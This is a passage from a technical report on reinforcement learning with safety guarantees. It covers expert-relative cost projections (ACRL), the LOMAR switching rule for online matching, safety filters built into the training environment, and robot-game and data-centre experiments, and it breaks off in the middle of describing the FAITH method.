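*Regret* here means the reward of the best uncorrected policy minus the reward of the corrected learner, summed over K training episodes. When a weighted sum of known features can describe the random dynamics, Yang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the regret is at most

K·E[Σₕ Lₕ·max(η − (λε + b + Gₕ)/Γₕ, 0)] + Õ(√(H³V²K)).

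The first term accounts for the reward lost because of the constraint. η is the greatest distance between the expert's action and the best uncorrected policy's action, and the fraction is a deviation that the rule always allows. Their difference is how far the projection may keep the learner from its ideal action. Lₕ converts that distance into lost reward, and Gₕ is the surplus S when S is positive.

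In the invented example, suppose η is 4, each missing unit reduces the reward by 1, and there is no surplus. The rule allows deviations of at least 0.5, 0.67 and 2, so the three shortfalls are 3.5, 3.33 and 2, and the bound is 8.83 per episode. Raising b from 1 to 7 reduces the bound to 3.33, but more training does not reduce it.

The second term is the loss due to learning. H is the number of rounds in an episode, V is an upper limit on the total reward, and Õ omits constants and logarithms. The term grows with the square root of K, so four times as many episodes halve the average loss per episode from learning.

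Reducing the slack leaves the learner fewer actions to explore, so it learns faster but performs worse in the end.

Yang and colleagues call the loss from the constraint "intrinsic and inevitable", which is true of some of it whenever the best uncorrected policy breaks the limit. But the first term is an upper bound, and the rule also rejects some policies that would satisfy the constraint, as it did with the first proposal in the example. Part of the loss therefore comes from not knowing the dynamics, and better estimates of the constants would reduce it. If the engineers had used the expert's true constant, ½ instead of 1, the largest deviation in the first hour would have been 0.62 instead of 0.5.

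### If the constants are wrong

Overestimating the constants loses some reward but keeps the guarantee, while underestimating them removes it. Yang and colleagues argue that engineers already know enough about cooling plants, power grids and data centres to estimate the constants, and that no algorithm could guarantee an anytime constraint without some such knowledge. That is fair, but some equipment has thresholds. If a server shuts down at a certain temperature, a tiny change in the action can cause a large jump in the cost, and no reasonable constant is large enough to account for it.

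*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) relies more on data. Its algorithm, SOOPER, learns a model of the system and estimates how uncertain that model is. At each step, it predicts the cost of taking the learner's action and then following the expert, adding a penalty where the model is uncertain. If this prediction plus the cost so far reaches a fixed budget, the expert acts instead. The learner trains inside the model, where an episode ends as soon as the expert would step in.

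The predictions become less conservative as data accumulate, whereas ACRL's weights stay equally conservative throughout training. In return, SOOPER has a weaker guarantee because it limits only the expected cost, with high probability, so a single episode can still exceed the budget. The proof also assumes known Lipschitz constants, although the practical version models the system with neural networks.

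### The carbon-aware computing experiment

Yang and colleagues tested ACRL on a simulated data centre that can postpone jobs such as model training. Every hour, the controller chooses how much energy to use for computing. The reward increases with the work done and includes penalties for exceeding the available renewable energy and for abrupt changes. The hourly cost is x² + x + 1, where x is the work still waiting, so it is at least 1. The expert ignores revenue and carbon, and schedules as much computing as it can to keep the queue short.

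The renewable supply data came from the California grid operator's hourly records for 2019, and the demand data came from Microsoft Azure's processor use in the same year. The simulation added random variation to how much work each unit of energy completes and to how much waiting work customers withdraw. Yang and colleagues expanded the first three months into 4,000 training episodes and kept the last two months for testing. All the learners had two hidden layers of 40 neurons.

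The expert's cost per test episode averaged 27.92 and was 34.95 at worst. An uncorrected learner, trained only on reward, averaged 2,070 and reached 5,016 at worst. A third policy, trained to keep its *expected* cost within a limit relative to the expert, met that limit on average but violated the anytime constraint at a rate of 27.5 percent with λ = 2 and 58.6 percent with λ = 6. The rate was higher under the looser limit, perhaps because a higher allowed average leaves more room for bad episodes. Policies with the projection had no violations, even when the network was random.

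This is good evidence that the projection works in simulation, though the result depends on the constants. A quadratic cost has a Lipschitz constant only if the queue has a maximum length, and the published settings do not list the values used.

Learning went roughly as the theory predicts. ACRL settled faster at λ = 2 and b = 2 than under looser limits, but after about 200 episodes its regret was lower under the looser limits.

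Yang and colleagues also simulated a small data centre that runs AI models on renewable power stored in a battery, with a limit on carbon emissions. The policy constrained only in expectation had lower regret there than ACRL at the same settings, λ = 5 and b = 6, because ACRL's guarantee is stricter. Raising λ to 7 reduced ACRL's regret. The cost can be zero in this problem, so the first allowance is b, and a larger λ helps only after the system has incurred some costs.

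### Training with the projection, or adding it afterwards

The first experiment includes a direct test of in-loop training. Yang and colleagues added the projection to the learner trained only on reward and compared the combination with ACRL, which has the same network architecture and correction. ACRL had lower regret at every λ and b they tried.

The size of the gain is less clear, because Yang and colleagues plot the values but do not give the numbers. In the version of the chart in Yang's *Learning-Augmented Online Decision Making with Guaranteed Trustworthiness* (2023), the regret axis for the two trained pairs runs from 30 to 60. A random network with the projection had a regret of 61 to 64.5. Even under the loosest limit, then, ACRL's regret was roughly half that of the random network.

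Much of this remaining regret is probably due to the constraint itself. The loosest setting, λ = 10 and b = 6, allows an average cost of about 451 over 24 hours, while the uncorrected learner used as the benchmark for regret had an average cost of 2,070. In-loop training cannot recover reward that depends on leaving so much work undone.

Yang and colleagues attribute ACRL's advantage to learning in the system that the projection creates. This likely helps because ACRL can save some of its allowance for the hours when renewable power is scarce. The standalone learner's proposals are so far from the expert's that the projection probably changes most of them, and the learner and projection together then use the allowance as fast as it arrives.

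ACRL may also have benefited from an extra input. Yang and colleagues include the remaining allowance in its state, but the environment where the standalone learner trained has no allowance. The comparison may therefore combine the effect of in-loop training with the effect of knowing the allowance. Training a version of ACRL without this input would separate the two effects.

*Bandits with Anytime Knapsacks* provides related evidence from a simpler problem, in which a policy repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards and costs and must keep its total spending below a limit that rises each round. An existing algorithm can meet the limit with an added rule that forces it to choose a null option when too little budget is left. In simulations, these forced choices could lose more reward than a policy that considered the limit when choosing.

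## Training a policy whose decisions may be switched for the expert's

Blending and projection both need actions that can vary continuously. A website that picks one advertisement for each visitor cannot show 30 percent of one and 70 percent of another, so a correction must use either the learner's choice or the expert's. Li, Yang and Ren (2023) designed such a correction, called LOMAR, in *Learning for Edge-Weighted Online Bipartite Matching with Robustness Guarantees*, and trained a learner with the correction applied during training.

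The website's problem is an example of *online bipartite matching*. Items from one group arrive one at a time, and a controller matches each to an item in a second, fixed group or leaves it unmatched. Here the visitors arrive one at a time, and the advertisers are the fixed group. Advertiser u pays for at most cᵤ visitors, and showing its ad to visitor v earns the website wᵤᵥ. The website learns the values wᵤᵥ for visitor v only when v arrives. It must then choose an advertiser that hasn't reached its limit, or show no ad, and it cannot change the choice later.

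Early choices can therefore do lasting harm even when they look equally good. Choo, Gouleakis and colleagues (2024), in *Online bipartite matching with imperfect advice*, give a small example. The first visitor suits either of two advertisers, each of which can take one visitor, and the second visitor suits only one of them. If the website gives the first visitor to the advertiser the second visitor needs, it places one ad instead of two. An opponent can repeat this case, so no deterministic rule can guarantee more than half of the best possible number of matches.

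Since the aim is now to maximise a reward, competitive ratios are at most 1 and higher is better.

### Why the reward so far is not enough

LOMAR guarantees that the pair earns at least a set share κ of the expert's reward on every instance. (Li and colleagues write this share as ρ, but this report already uses ρ for prediction error.) At κ = 1 the pair must earn at least as much as the expert, and at κ = 0 the learner is unconstrained.

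An obvious rule is to follow the learner as long as doing so would keep the pair's reward so far at or above κ times the expert's. Suppose κ = 0.6, a shoe shop and a bank have one place each, and the expert is Greedy, which always picks the available advertiser with the highest value.

| Visitor | Value with the shoe shop | Value with the bank | Expert's choice | Learner's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
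| 1 | 4 | 5 | Bank | Shoe shop |
| 2 | 10 | 1 | Shoe shop | Bank |

Sending the first visitor to the shoe shop would give the pair 4 against the expert's 5, or 80 percent, so the obvious rule accepts that choice. Only the bank then has a place for the second visitor, and the pair finishes with 5. The expert, running separately, still has the place at the shoe shop and finishes with 15, so the pair's share falls to 33 percent.

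### The switching condition

LOMAR therefore counts what the expert could still earn from places that the pair has already used. It follows the learner only if

R + w ≥ κ(Rᵉ + Σᵤ max(nᵤ − nᵤᵉ, 0)·wᵤᵐᵃˣ) − B.

- R is the pair's reward before this visitor, and w is the value of the learner's proposal.
- Rᵉ is the total reward the expert would have by now, including this visitor, if it had made every choice itself.
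- nᵤ is the number of advertiser u's places that the pair will have used if it follows the learner, and nᵤᵉ is the number the expert would have used.
- wᵤᵐᵃˣ is the most that any visitor can be worth with advertiser u.
- B is a fixed allowance, which can be zero.

The sum is a reserve, like the one in RCL. In the example, the learner's first proposal would use a place with the shoe shop that the expert has kept free, and that place could be worth 10. The condition becomes 4 ≥ 0.6(5 + 10) = 9, which is false, so the website shows the bank's ad. The second visitor can then go to the shoe shop, for a total of 15.

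At κ = 0.25 the right side would be 0.25 × 15 = 3.75, and the website would follow the learner because its total of 5 would be higher. The website would also follow the learner at κ = 0.6 with an allowance of B = 5, but the guarantee would weaken to 5 less than 0.6 times the expert's reward. The allowance matters most at the start of the day. With B = 0, the learner cannot leave the first visitor without an ad to save a place, because a reward of 0 is less than 0.6 × 5.

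If nobody knows the largest possible values, the engineers can treat them as infinite. The pair then never uses more of any advertiser's places than the expert has. The reserve also does not depend on how many visitors are still to come, so it is as large for the last visitor as for the first. A website that knew how many were left could probably use a smaller reserve.

The guarantee holds for any network, for reasons similar to those for RCL. Suppose the inequality held after the previous visitor. If the website follows the learner, the condition ensures that the inequality still holds. If the website follows the expert, both rewards rise by w, but the right side rises by only κw and the reserve does not change. If the website can't follow the expert because the expert's chosen advertiser has no places left in the real run, it shows no ad. The expert's reward then rises by at most wᵤᵐᵃˣ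 and the reserve for that advertiser falls by wᵤᵐᵃˣ, so the right side cannot rise.

As with the projections, the guarantee depends on the expert's own guarantee. Greedy's worst-case ratio is 1/(1 + r), where r is the largest ratio of highest to lowest value for any one advertiser. If values run from 1 to 10, Greedy guarantees only 9 percent of the best plan, and the pair at κ = 0.6 guarantees about 5 percent.

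Some advertisers accept extra visitors but pay only for the best cᵤ. Greedy then guarantees half the value of the best plan, and LOMAR needs a different reserve. This reserve is the largest lead that later visitors could cancel, given that the least valuable visitors drop out first. Suppose an advertiser pays for two visitors. The pair has given it visitors worth 2 and 9, and the expert would have given it visitors worth 4 and 5, so the pair leads by 2. Two later visitors worth 10 each would replace all of these and bring both totals to 20, so the reserve must cover the full lead of 2.

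Choo and colleagues criticise LOMAR because, by their account, its consistency (its ratio under perfect advice) is 1 − κ, so it can make full use of perfect advice only at κ = 0, where it has no guarantee. This figure must be too low at high κ, since at κ = 1 and B = 0 the pair earns at least as much as the expert. But the complaint is fair, because the rule can block a perfect learner. Their own algorithm tests the advice on the first few arrivals and abandons it if it is poor. It nearly keeps the expert's ratio and loses nothing when the advice is perfect, but only if all matches have equal value and the visitors arrive in random order. They prove that if an opponent chooses the order, no algorithm can be optimal on perfect advice and also guarantee more than half the value of the best plan on bad advice.

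### Why the learner gets almost no signal at first

For each advertiser, LOMAR's learner takes the value of matching the visitor with that advertiser and a summary of the matches so far, and outputs a threshold. It proposes the advertiser with the highest score, which is the value minus the threshold, or no ad if every score is below zero. The summary covers the matches actually made, including any switched to the expert's choice, so the learner trains on situations that switching has created.

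Before training, the thresholds are arbitrary and the proposals are often bad, so the switch rejects nearly all of them. The website still gets a good reward from the expert's choices. Li and colleagues call this a *gridlock*, because the learner gets practice only when the switch accepts its proposals, which rarely happens until the learner has practiced.

Unlike blending, a hard switch also gives no useful derivative, because a small change in a score usually leaves the executed choice unchanged and occasionally flips it. Policy-gradient methods, which try choices at random and make the successful ones more likely, don't need a derivative of the switch. But they still need the trial choices to affect the reward, and here almost every trial executes the expert's choice.

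*Adaptive Expert Guidance for Efficient On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Affinita, Xu and colleagues, 2026) derives the size of this loss in a simpler setting, where a random draw decides whether the learner or the expert controls each block of several steps. The expert's blocks drop out of the learner's policy gradient. If the expert controls 90 percent of the blocks, the reward trains the learner on only the other 10 percent.

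In LOMAR, whether the expert's decision replaces the policy's depends on what the policy proposes, so in principle the policy could also learn which proposals are kept. An untrained policy rarely makes a proposal that is both kept and different from the expert's choice.

One solution is to train the learner alone first and add the switch later. Li and colleagues object that this requires training a second network, and that the learner may stay stuck near a policy suited to acting alone.

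### A random switch for training

Their remedy is to make the switch random during training. Let Δ be the left side of the switching condition minus the right side, so the hard switch follows the learner whenever Δ is at least zero. In training, the probability of following it is

q = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/t)),

where t is a *temperature*. The table shows q for a proposal that misses the condition by 5, as the shoe shop did, and for one that meets it with 5 to spare.

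| Temperature | q at Δ = −5 | q at Δ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.007 | 0.993 |

At a high temperature t, the switch chooses the learner's or the expert's decision with nearly equal probability, and the learner can try most of its proposed decisions. As t approaches zero, the switch becomes the hard switch. Li and colleagues suggest starting with a high temperature and lowering it as the learner improves.

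The probability of executing a choice x is then

P(x) = q·P_learner(x) + (1 − q)·P_expert(x).

(The published equation has the two weights the other way round, and the published switching condition lacks the plus sign before the reserve. Both appear to be misprints, since the definition of q and the proof agree with the versions given here.)

Training simulates a number of runs, samples every choice from P, and changes the network's weights W by

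α·Σᵢ [Σᵥ ∇log P(xᵢᵥ)]·(total reward of run i),

where α is a step size and ∇ is the gradient with respect to W. Each run pushes up the probability of the choices it contains, in proportion to its total reward, so choices that tend to appear in high-reward runs become more likely.

Suppose the learner always proposes the shoe shop for the first visitor. At t = 10, the website carries out this proposal in 38 percent of the training runs and finishes with 5. In the other runs it follows the expert and finishes with 15. Comparing the two outcomes lets the update shift the learner towards the bank. At t = 1, the website would carry out the proposal in only 7 of every 1,000 runs. Some of these runs break the guarantee, but training happens offline, so nobody loses money.

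Li and colleagues stress that the random switch is differentiable, but as written, Δ depends on the network only through discrete choices, so a small change in W usually leaves q unchanged. The benefit probably comes mostly from the random switch giving each proposal a real chance of being executed, which a hard switch does not do.

### Experiments with film recommendations

Li and colleagues tested LOMAR on MovieLens, a set of film ratings with 6,040 users and 3,952 films. Users arrive one at a time, the controller recommends a film to each, and the reward depends on the user's preferences. Each instance is a small random sample of users and films. The expert is Greedy, which outperformed the other hand-designed rules in earlier work.

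The learner has three layers of 100 neurons. Li and colleagues trained one version without the switch, then tested it both alone and with the hard switch added, a combination they call DRL-OS. DRL-OS and LOMAR have the same architecture, expert and switch, so comparing them isolates the effect of training with the switch in the loop.

The average reward was 13.209 for the best plan, 12.909 for the learner alone and 11.000 for Greedy. The worst ratio of reward to the best plan's reward was 0.544 for the learner alone and 0.723 for Greedy. The next table compares the two corrected pairs, with LOMAR trained and tested at the same κ.

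| κ | Average, standalone | Average, in-loop | Worst ratio, standalone | Worst ratio, in-loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 12.315 | 12.364 | 0.800 | 0.819 |
| 0.6 | 11.919 | 11.990 | 0.787 | 0.807 |
| 0.8 | 11.524 | 11.561 | 0.773 | 0.765 |

In-loop training raised the average reward at every setting, but only by 0.3 to 0.6 percent. Adding the switch had lowered the standalone learner's average reward by 0.594 at κ = 0.4, 0.990 at κ = 0.6 and 1.385 at κ = 0.8. In-loop training recovered 8, 7 and 3 percent of these losses. In the charging-station experiment with RCL, it recovered 73 percent of the loss at the best setting.

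Chance in training could partly explain gains this small. Li and colleagues also tested each in-loop learner at the other values of κ. The learner trained at the test value always had the best average, which suggests a real effect. However, at κ = 0.6 that learner led the one trained at 0.8 by only 0.001. At κ = 0.4, the learners trained at 0.6 and 0.8 averaged 12.288 and 12.284, slightly below the standalone learner's 12.315. An engineer who expects to loosen the guarantee after deployment should therefore plan to retrain, or at least run the standalone learner for comparison.

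Surprisingly, the worst ratios were poorer under a stricter guarantee. Both pairs had their best worst ratio at κ = 0.4, and it was better than Greedy's. This is probably because the guarantee is relative to Greedy, which has a mediocre worst case itself. A higher κ makes the pair follow Greedy's choices more closely, including the poor ones. Li and colleagues add that a few hard instances can change these figures. Raising κ above 0.4 brought no benefit on the test data, so the case for a higher value depends on instances that the test did not contain.

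The gain in average reward may have been small because much of the loss is unavoidable. The reserve is calculated as if every extra place the pair uses could have gone to the most valuable possible visitor, so the condition may block good plans whatever the learner proposes. Another possible cause is the difference between the switch in training and the one in use.

### The soft switch in training and the hard switch in use

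The guarantee does not depend on this difference, because the deployed pair always uses the hard switch. The average reward can be lower, though, because the learner has adapted to a switch that sometimes accepts forbidden proposals and sometimes rejects permitted ones.

Rejecting permitted proposals can discourage the learner from making longer plans. Suppose a plan needs three proposals in a row, each permitted by a margin of 5. The hard switch would accept all three, but at t = 5 the soft switch accepts each with probability 0.73, so the learner completes the whole plan in only 39 percent of training runs. If completing two thirds of the plan is worth less than following the expert throughout, the learner may give up on a plan that would have worked after deployment.

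Lowering the temperature narrows the difference, but lowering it too soon restores the gridlock. *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in another network that trains with soft choices and runs with hard ones. The network learns to write discrete programs while its temperatures fall to 0.5. Accuracy was zero when the temperatures fell over 1,000 training steps, 0.41 over 5,000, and perfect over 10,000 or more. LOMAR will need a different pace and different temperatures. Δ is measured in units of reward, so a temperature that suits films, where the total reward for a run is about 12, would be far too low where the total is in the thousands.

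*Elastic Attention* (2026) uses the same method for a language model that makes yes-or-no choices about how to process its input. A high temperature early in training provides plenty of gradient, and a low one later brings the choices close to the hard ones used in deployment.

*Mind the Gap* (2025) measures the difference in accuracy between soft networks and their hard versions, using image classifiers built from logic gates. Adding random noise in training and computing the output from the hard choices, while still taking gradients from the soft ones, almost removed the gap. An engineer could easily make the same measurement for LOMAR by running the trained learner on held-out instances, once with the final soft switch and once with the hard one. If the learner gets a lower reward with the hard switch than other learners do, more training at a lower temperature may help. Once the switch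 accepts a good share of the proposals, the engineer could also finish training with the hard switch, because the gridlock has gone by then. Li and colleagues did not test this.

### Learning which expert to follow

In LOMAR the switching rule is fixed and the learner adapts to it. In *Online Matching via Reinforcement Learning*, Mignacco, Jonckheere and Stoltz (2025) instead fix several experts and learn which one to follow in each state. Items wait in queues, and the experts are simple rules, such as "match from the longest queue" or "make the match with the highest payoff".

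The algorithm begins by giving every expert the same probability in each state. It then estimates each expert's *advantage*, which is how much more total reward the system would collect by following that expert instead of the current mixture for the next step. Experts with higher accumulated advantages get higher probabilities. The early training problem does not arise in the same form, because the system always carries out the chosen expert's action, so every pick produces evidence about that expert.

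Mignacco and colleagues prove that the average shortfall from the best possible mixture, over T updates with K experts, is at most

ε/(1 − γ) + B_T/((1 − γ)²T).

ε is the bias in the estimated advantages, and γ is the weight on the next step's reward relative to the present one. B_T grows roughly as √(T ln K), so the second term shrinks as learning continues, while the first remains until the estimates improve. This guarantee is weaker than LOMAR's because it concerns expected reward, so the result on a particular day can still be terrible. It is also relative to the best mixture of the experts. If no expert would ever make a certain match, the algorithm cannot make it either, whereas LOMAR's learner can propose it.

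In a simulated organ exchange with four blood types, three levels of urgency and 27 possible actions, a learned mixture of three experts did as well as the best of them. A mixture of only two did better than either. Standard reinforcement learning without experts improved quickly at first and then stalled. Learning to choose among a few sensible rules was apparently much easier than learning to choose freely among all the actions.

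The two approaches could be combined. Li and colleagues suggest merging several experts into one before applying LOMAR, and a learned mixture would be a natural choice for that merged expert. However, the guarantee would then be relative to the mixture, which may have no worst-case bound of its own.

Other recent methods also learn or adjust the choice between policies. *Soft Switching Expert Policies for Controlling Systems with Uncertain Parameters* (2025) trains one expert for each of several simulated versions of a machine, then averages their actions with weights that it updates from observations of the real one. It offers no stability guarantee yet, and Shen and colleagues' result on averaged controllers shows why one is needed. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) studies a learner that hands over to the expert once and never takes control back. It measures performance over the whole episode,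 including the part after the handover. A late handover can be harmful, as it was for Cramer and colleagues' racing car.

Affinita and colleagues let the training process set the expert's share of control. The share rises while the expert's blocks earn clearly more than the learner's. Once the learner has caught up, a small penalty on using the expert pushes the share down. In their tests on 34 tasks, it fell to zero. Like RL-AR, the method ends with a learner that works alone.

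Affinita and colleagues train the learner to imitate the expert's actions on the blocks that the expert controls, so the learner also learns from those blocks. This part of their method might still help with LOMAR, where the switch always accepts a proposal that matches the expert's available choice. Some early imitation would therefore get the learner past the gridlock without a high temperature, though too much could leave the learner copying Greedy's mistakes.

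## Training with a safety filter as part of the environment

A typical safety filter's output depends only on the present state and the learner's proposed action, so an engineer can put the filter inside the simulator and train the learner with a standard algorithm, without extra inputs or new gradient formulas. By contrast, the actions that a cost-limiting projection or switch allows depend on the costs the pair and the expert have accumulated so far.

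### The filtered decision process

A cart moves along an aisle with a wall at each end. It can speed up or brake at up to 2 metres per second squared, so at 5 metres per second it needs 6.25 metres to stop. If it is heading toward a wall at that speed and is 6 metres away, no action can prevent a crash. A filter has to keep the cart out of states like this one as well as away from the walls.

Oh and colleagues therefore define Ω* as the largest set of states from which some policy can keep the system free of failure forever. An action is *safe* if the next state is certain to be in Ω*. A perfect filter, as before, replaces every unsafe proposed action with a safe one and leaves safe actions unchanged.

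With R(s, p) again standing for the executed action, the *filtered decision process* has the same proposals as the original system but different dynamics and rewards:

P_R(s′ | s, p) = P(s′ | s, R(s, p)),

r_R(s, p) = r(s, R(s, p)).

When the filter is part of the environment, proposing to accelerate near the wall is another way to slow the cart. The controller learns this from data, as it learns the effects of friction. If the filter stays the same throughout training, the result is an ordinary Markov decision process, so any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can run on it.

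### Why a perfect filter costs nothing in the end

Suppose that the filter is perfect, rewards are bounded and every episode starts in Ω*. Oh and colleagues prove three claims:

1. The system never fails, during training or afterwards, whatever the learner proposes.
2. An algorithm that provably converges on ordinary decision processes also converges on the filtered one.
3. If the learner's expected total reward in the filtered process is within ε of the best possible, the learner and filter together are within ε of the best safe policy for the original system.

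The first claim holds because each executed action keeps the system in Ω*, where the next one will do the same. The second holds because the filtered process meets the usual conditions of fixed dynamics and bounded rewards. (The algorithm's other requirements, such as trying every action often enough, still apply.)

The third claim takes a little more work. In the filtered process, the best achievable value from each state satisfies

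V(s) = max over all proposals p of {r(s, R(s, p)) + γE[V(s′)]},

where γ < 1 is the weight on the next step's value. The value of the best safe policy satisfies

V(s) = max over safe actions x of {r(s, x) + γE[V(s′)]}.

The filter turns every proposal into a safe action and leaves safe proposals unchanged. Maximizing over proposals therefore covers the same executed actions as maximizing over safe actions, so the two equations are the same. Because γ is below 1, they have only one bounded solution, and the best values are equal. When the learner runs behind the filter in the original system, the states and rewards are the same as in the filtered process, so its shortfall is still ε.

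The theorem describes the outcome of successful training, but it does not guarantee that a particular neural network will reach that outcome. Such a guarantee would need a convergence proof, which deep reinforcement learning rarely has. The theorem also does not cover a policy trained without the filter.

### What an over-cautious filter costs

Suppose the cart has to travel 25 metres from one end of the aisle to the other as fast as possible, starting and finishing at rest. The fastest safe trip takes 7.1 seconds, with the cart accelerating for the first half of the distance and braking for the second. A perfect filter allows this trip.

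Now suppose the engineers don't fully trust the brakes, so they build the filter for a braking rate of 1 metre per second squared instead of 2. The cart has to start slowing down much earlier, and the fastest permitted trip takes 8.7 seconds, 22 percent longer. More training cannot recover the lost time because the filter overrides any proposal to brake later. In the proof, the first maximum now covers only some of the safe actions, so the learner can do no better than the best policy the filter permits.

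*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) describes the extreme case, in which a filter is so conservative that it permits only trivial actions and the car stands at the side of the road forever.

The proof does not strictly require the filter to leave safe proposals unchanged. For example, a filter that halved every safe acceleration would not meet the definition of a perfect filter, but if the system accepted proposals twice as large, the learner could still obtain any safe acceleration and the best value would be the same. The best value falls when there is a useful safe action that no proposal can produce.

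Perfect filters are hard to build for complicated machines. The exact method computes Ω* by dynamic programming and, according to Oh and colleagues, does not scale beyond about six continuous state variables. Larger systems need approximations, which can be too restrictive in some states and too permissive in others.

### Tests in Safety Gymnasium

Oh and colleagues tested the approach on the simulated car described earlier, which either drives to a goal among pillars (the Goal task) or follows a circle at speed inside a square wall (the Circle task). Both tasks come from Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of benchmarks. The car has at least 40 sensor readings, too many for an exact filter, so they used reinforcement learning to train a fallback policy and a network that estimates whether a state is safe.

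They built two filters from these. The *value-based* filter relies on the network's estimate. The *rollout-based* filter simulates the proposed action and then up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and accepts the proposal only if the car comes almost to a stop without a failure. A stopped car stays safe, so this filter protects the car even where the network's estimate is wrong. It may still reject some safe actions when the learned fallback fails to stop the car but a better one would.

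With both filters, the learner used SAC, as RL-AR does. The baselines were SAC without a filter, where a violation ended the episode, and constrained policy optimization (CPO), which limits the expected cost of violations. Each method had five training runs with different random seeds.

Runs with the rollout-based filter had no violations. Runs with the value-based filter had some, but fewer than either baseline. On the Goal task, both filtered learners ended with about the same reward as unfiltered SAC, and CPO matched them only after much longer training. On the Circle task, the learner with the rollout-based filter earned clearly more reward than all the others. By the theorem, a filtered learner can do as well as the best safe policy but no better, so the baselines must have earned less than that policy would on Circle.

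The count of zero violations covers only the learner's training on the task, which took 100,000 steps for Goal and 150,000 for Circle. The fallback policy had already been trained for 2 million steps in simulation, presumably with many failures, since the filter has to learn where they happen. Engineers can reuse the filter for other tasks without repeating this training, as long as the dynamics and the forbidden states stay the same.

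These tests support the claim that a good filter need not lower performance. They do not measure the gain from training with the filter in the loop, because Oh and colleagues never ran either filter on a policy that had been trained without one.

### Robots that play against each other

*Turning Safety into Competence*, by Wu, Yang and colleagues, includes that missing test, though in a more complicated setting. Their method, S2C (Safety to Competence), trains four-legged robots to play a touchdown game. Two robots start at opposite ends of a 5.2 by 3 metre field, and the first to reach the other's line wins. A robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. In a collision, the robot closing in faster is at fault.

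An opponent complicates the theorem because the best policy now depends on what the opponent does. Wu and colleagues use *exploitability*, which measures how far a policy falls below the value of the game when it faces the most damaging opponent. They prove that if both robots have perfect filters, any equilibrium pair of policies in the filtered game is also an equilibrium among safe policies in the original game. If one robot could gain by switching to another safe policy, the filter would leave that policy unchanged, so the robot would gain in the filtered game too, which equilibrium rules out. The result does not cover an opponent that may break the safety rules.

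Training has two stages. In the first, a fallback policy learns to keep the robot safe against an adversary that tries to make it fail, while a critic learns to estimate how safe each action is. During play, the filter accepts a proposed action if the critic rates it as safe. Otherwise, it searches for a nearby action that passes, and uses the fallback policy if it finds none.

In the second stage, the robots learn the game with their filters switched on, using *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), which raises the probability of actions that did better than expected. The reward is +1 for scoring a touchdown and −1 for conceding one, plus a term that helps with walking and is gradually removed. To stop a robot from specialising against one opponent, 35 percent of the training games use earlier versions of the policies, mostly ones it beats about half the time.

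The four baselines used the same algorithm, network and training schedule but no filter. To discourage violations, one ended the episode, one subtracted a penalty, and two enforced a violation budget, one with CPO and the other with PPO-Lagrangian. Wu and colleagues also tested each baseline with S2C's filter added at deployment. The table shows the results of a round-robin tournament with five seeds per method. "Safe" is the percentage of games in which the robot committed no violation. In the asymmetric game, one robot attacks and the other defends its line until time runs out.

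| Method | Symmetric, won (%) | Symmetric, safe (%) | Asymmetric, won (%) | Asymmetric, safe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2C | 76.5 | 90.0 | 77.5 | 87.9 |
| Early termination | 56.0 | 84.2 | 68.1 | 69.7 |
| Early termination, filter added | 51.3 | 87.6 | 46.0 | 69.1 |
| Penalty | 52.8 | 75.9 | 51.4 | 68.9 |
| Penalty, filter added | 53.5 | 89.2 | 41.6 | 76.6 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 37.2 | 69.1 | 63.0 | 67.6 |
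| PPO-Lagrangian, filter added | 44.6 | 91.5 | 49.5 | 75.7 |
| CPO | 37.6 | 65.3 | 22.3 | 46.9 |
| CPO, filter added | 40.5 | 84.3 | 30.6 | 71.4 |

S2C won the most games in both versions. In the symmetric game, its strongest opponent in the pool beat it by a net 11 percent of games, while the baselines lost to their strongest opponents by a net 54 to 75 percent. The 11 percent is a lower bound on S2C's exploitability, because nobody trained an opponent specifically to beat it.

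Adding the filter at deployment had mixed effects. In the asymmetric game, it cut the early-termination policy's win rate from 68.1 to 46.0 percent without making the policy any safer, and it cut PPO-Lagrangian's from 63.0 to 49.5 percent. But CPO won more often with the filter in both games, probably because it had been losing many games through its own violations. In the symmetric game, three of the four baselines improved slightly.

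Wu and colleagues attribute the poor results of the filtered baselines to training without the filter, which leads to the frequent overrides. This is likely part of the reason, but the training objective also differs. The penalty and budget baselines had already learned to be cautious from extra safety terms in their objectives, and the filter then added more caution. S2C had no such terms. A cleaner test would train the early-termination policy twice, once with the filter and once without, and deploy both with the filter.

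The early-termination baseline's win rate also varied a lot between seeds in the asymmetric game, with a standard deviation of 12.5 points. S2C's 9.4-point lead over the unfiltered version is therefore less secure than its lead in the symmetric game. S2C still committed a violation in roughly one game in ten, so its filter is well short of the perfect one in the theorem.

### Trials against a human

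Wu and colleagues then put the policies on a real Unitree Go2 robot, which played the asymmetric game against a person. Each method had ten trials as attacker and ten as defender.

| Method | Attacks won | Attacks without a violation | Defences won | Defences without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2C | 7 | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| Early termination | 5 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Penalty | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
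| CPO | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

CPO had a perfect safety record in defence because it walked passively across the field and let the attacker through. S2C had the best results in both roles, but with ten trials each, its lead over early termination could easily be due to chance.

The person reached higher average peak speeds against S2C than against any other policy, which Wu and colleagues take as a sign that S2C faced harder play. But S2C may itself have caused the higher speeds, since a more capable robot gives its opponent more reason to run. The trials show that the whole S2C system works outside simulation. They did not include the filtered baselines, so they cannot separate the benefit of in-loop training from the benefit of having a filter.

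### Learning the filter and the policy together

*FAITH*, by Zhang, Singh and colleagues, comes closer to isolating in-loop training. It trains the filter at the same time as the learner, using a safety critic that predicts the worst harm Q(s, x) that will follow an action x, even if the system does its best to avoid harm from then on. A positive value means that a violation will occur. The filter is a network that receives the state and the proposal p, and learns to output the action x that minimises

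‖x − p‖² + λ·max(Q(s, x) + δ, 0),

where δ is a safety margin and λ a penalty weight that rises during training. (This λ is unrelated to the slack.) The first term keeps the executed action close to the proposal, and the second makes predicted harm expensive. A projection has no answer when no action is safe. This filter still has one, because a large λ then moves it towards the least harmful action.

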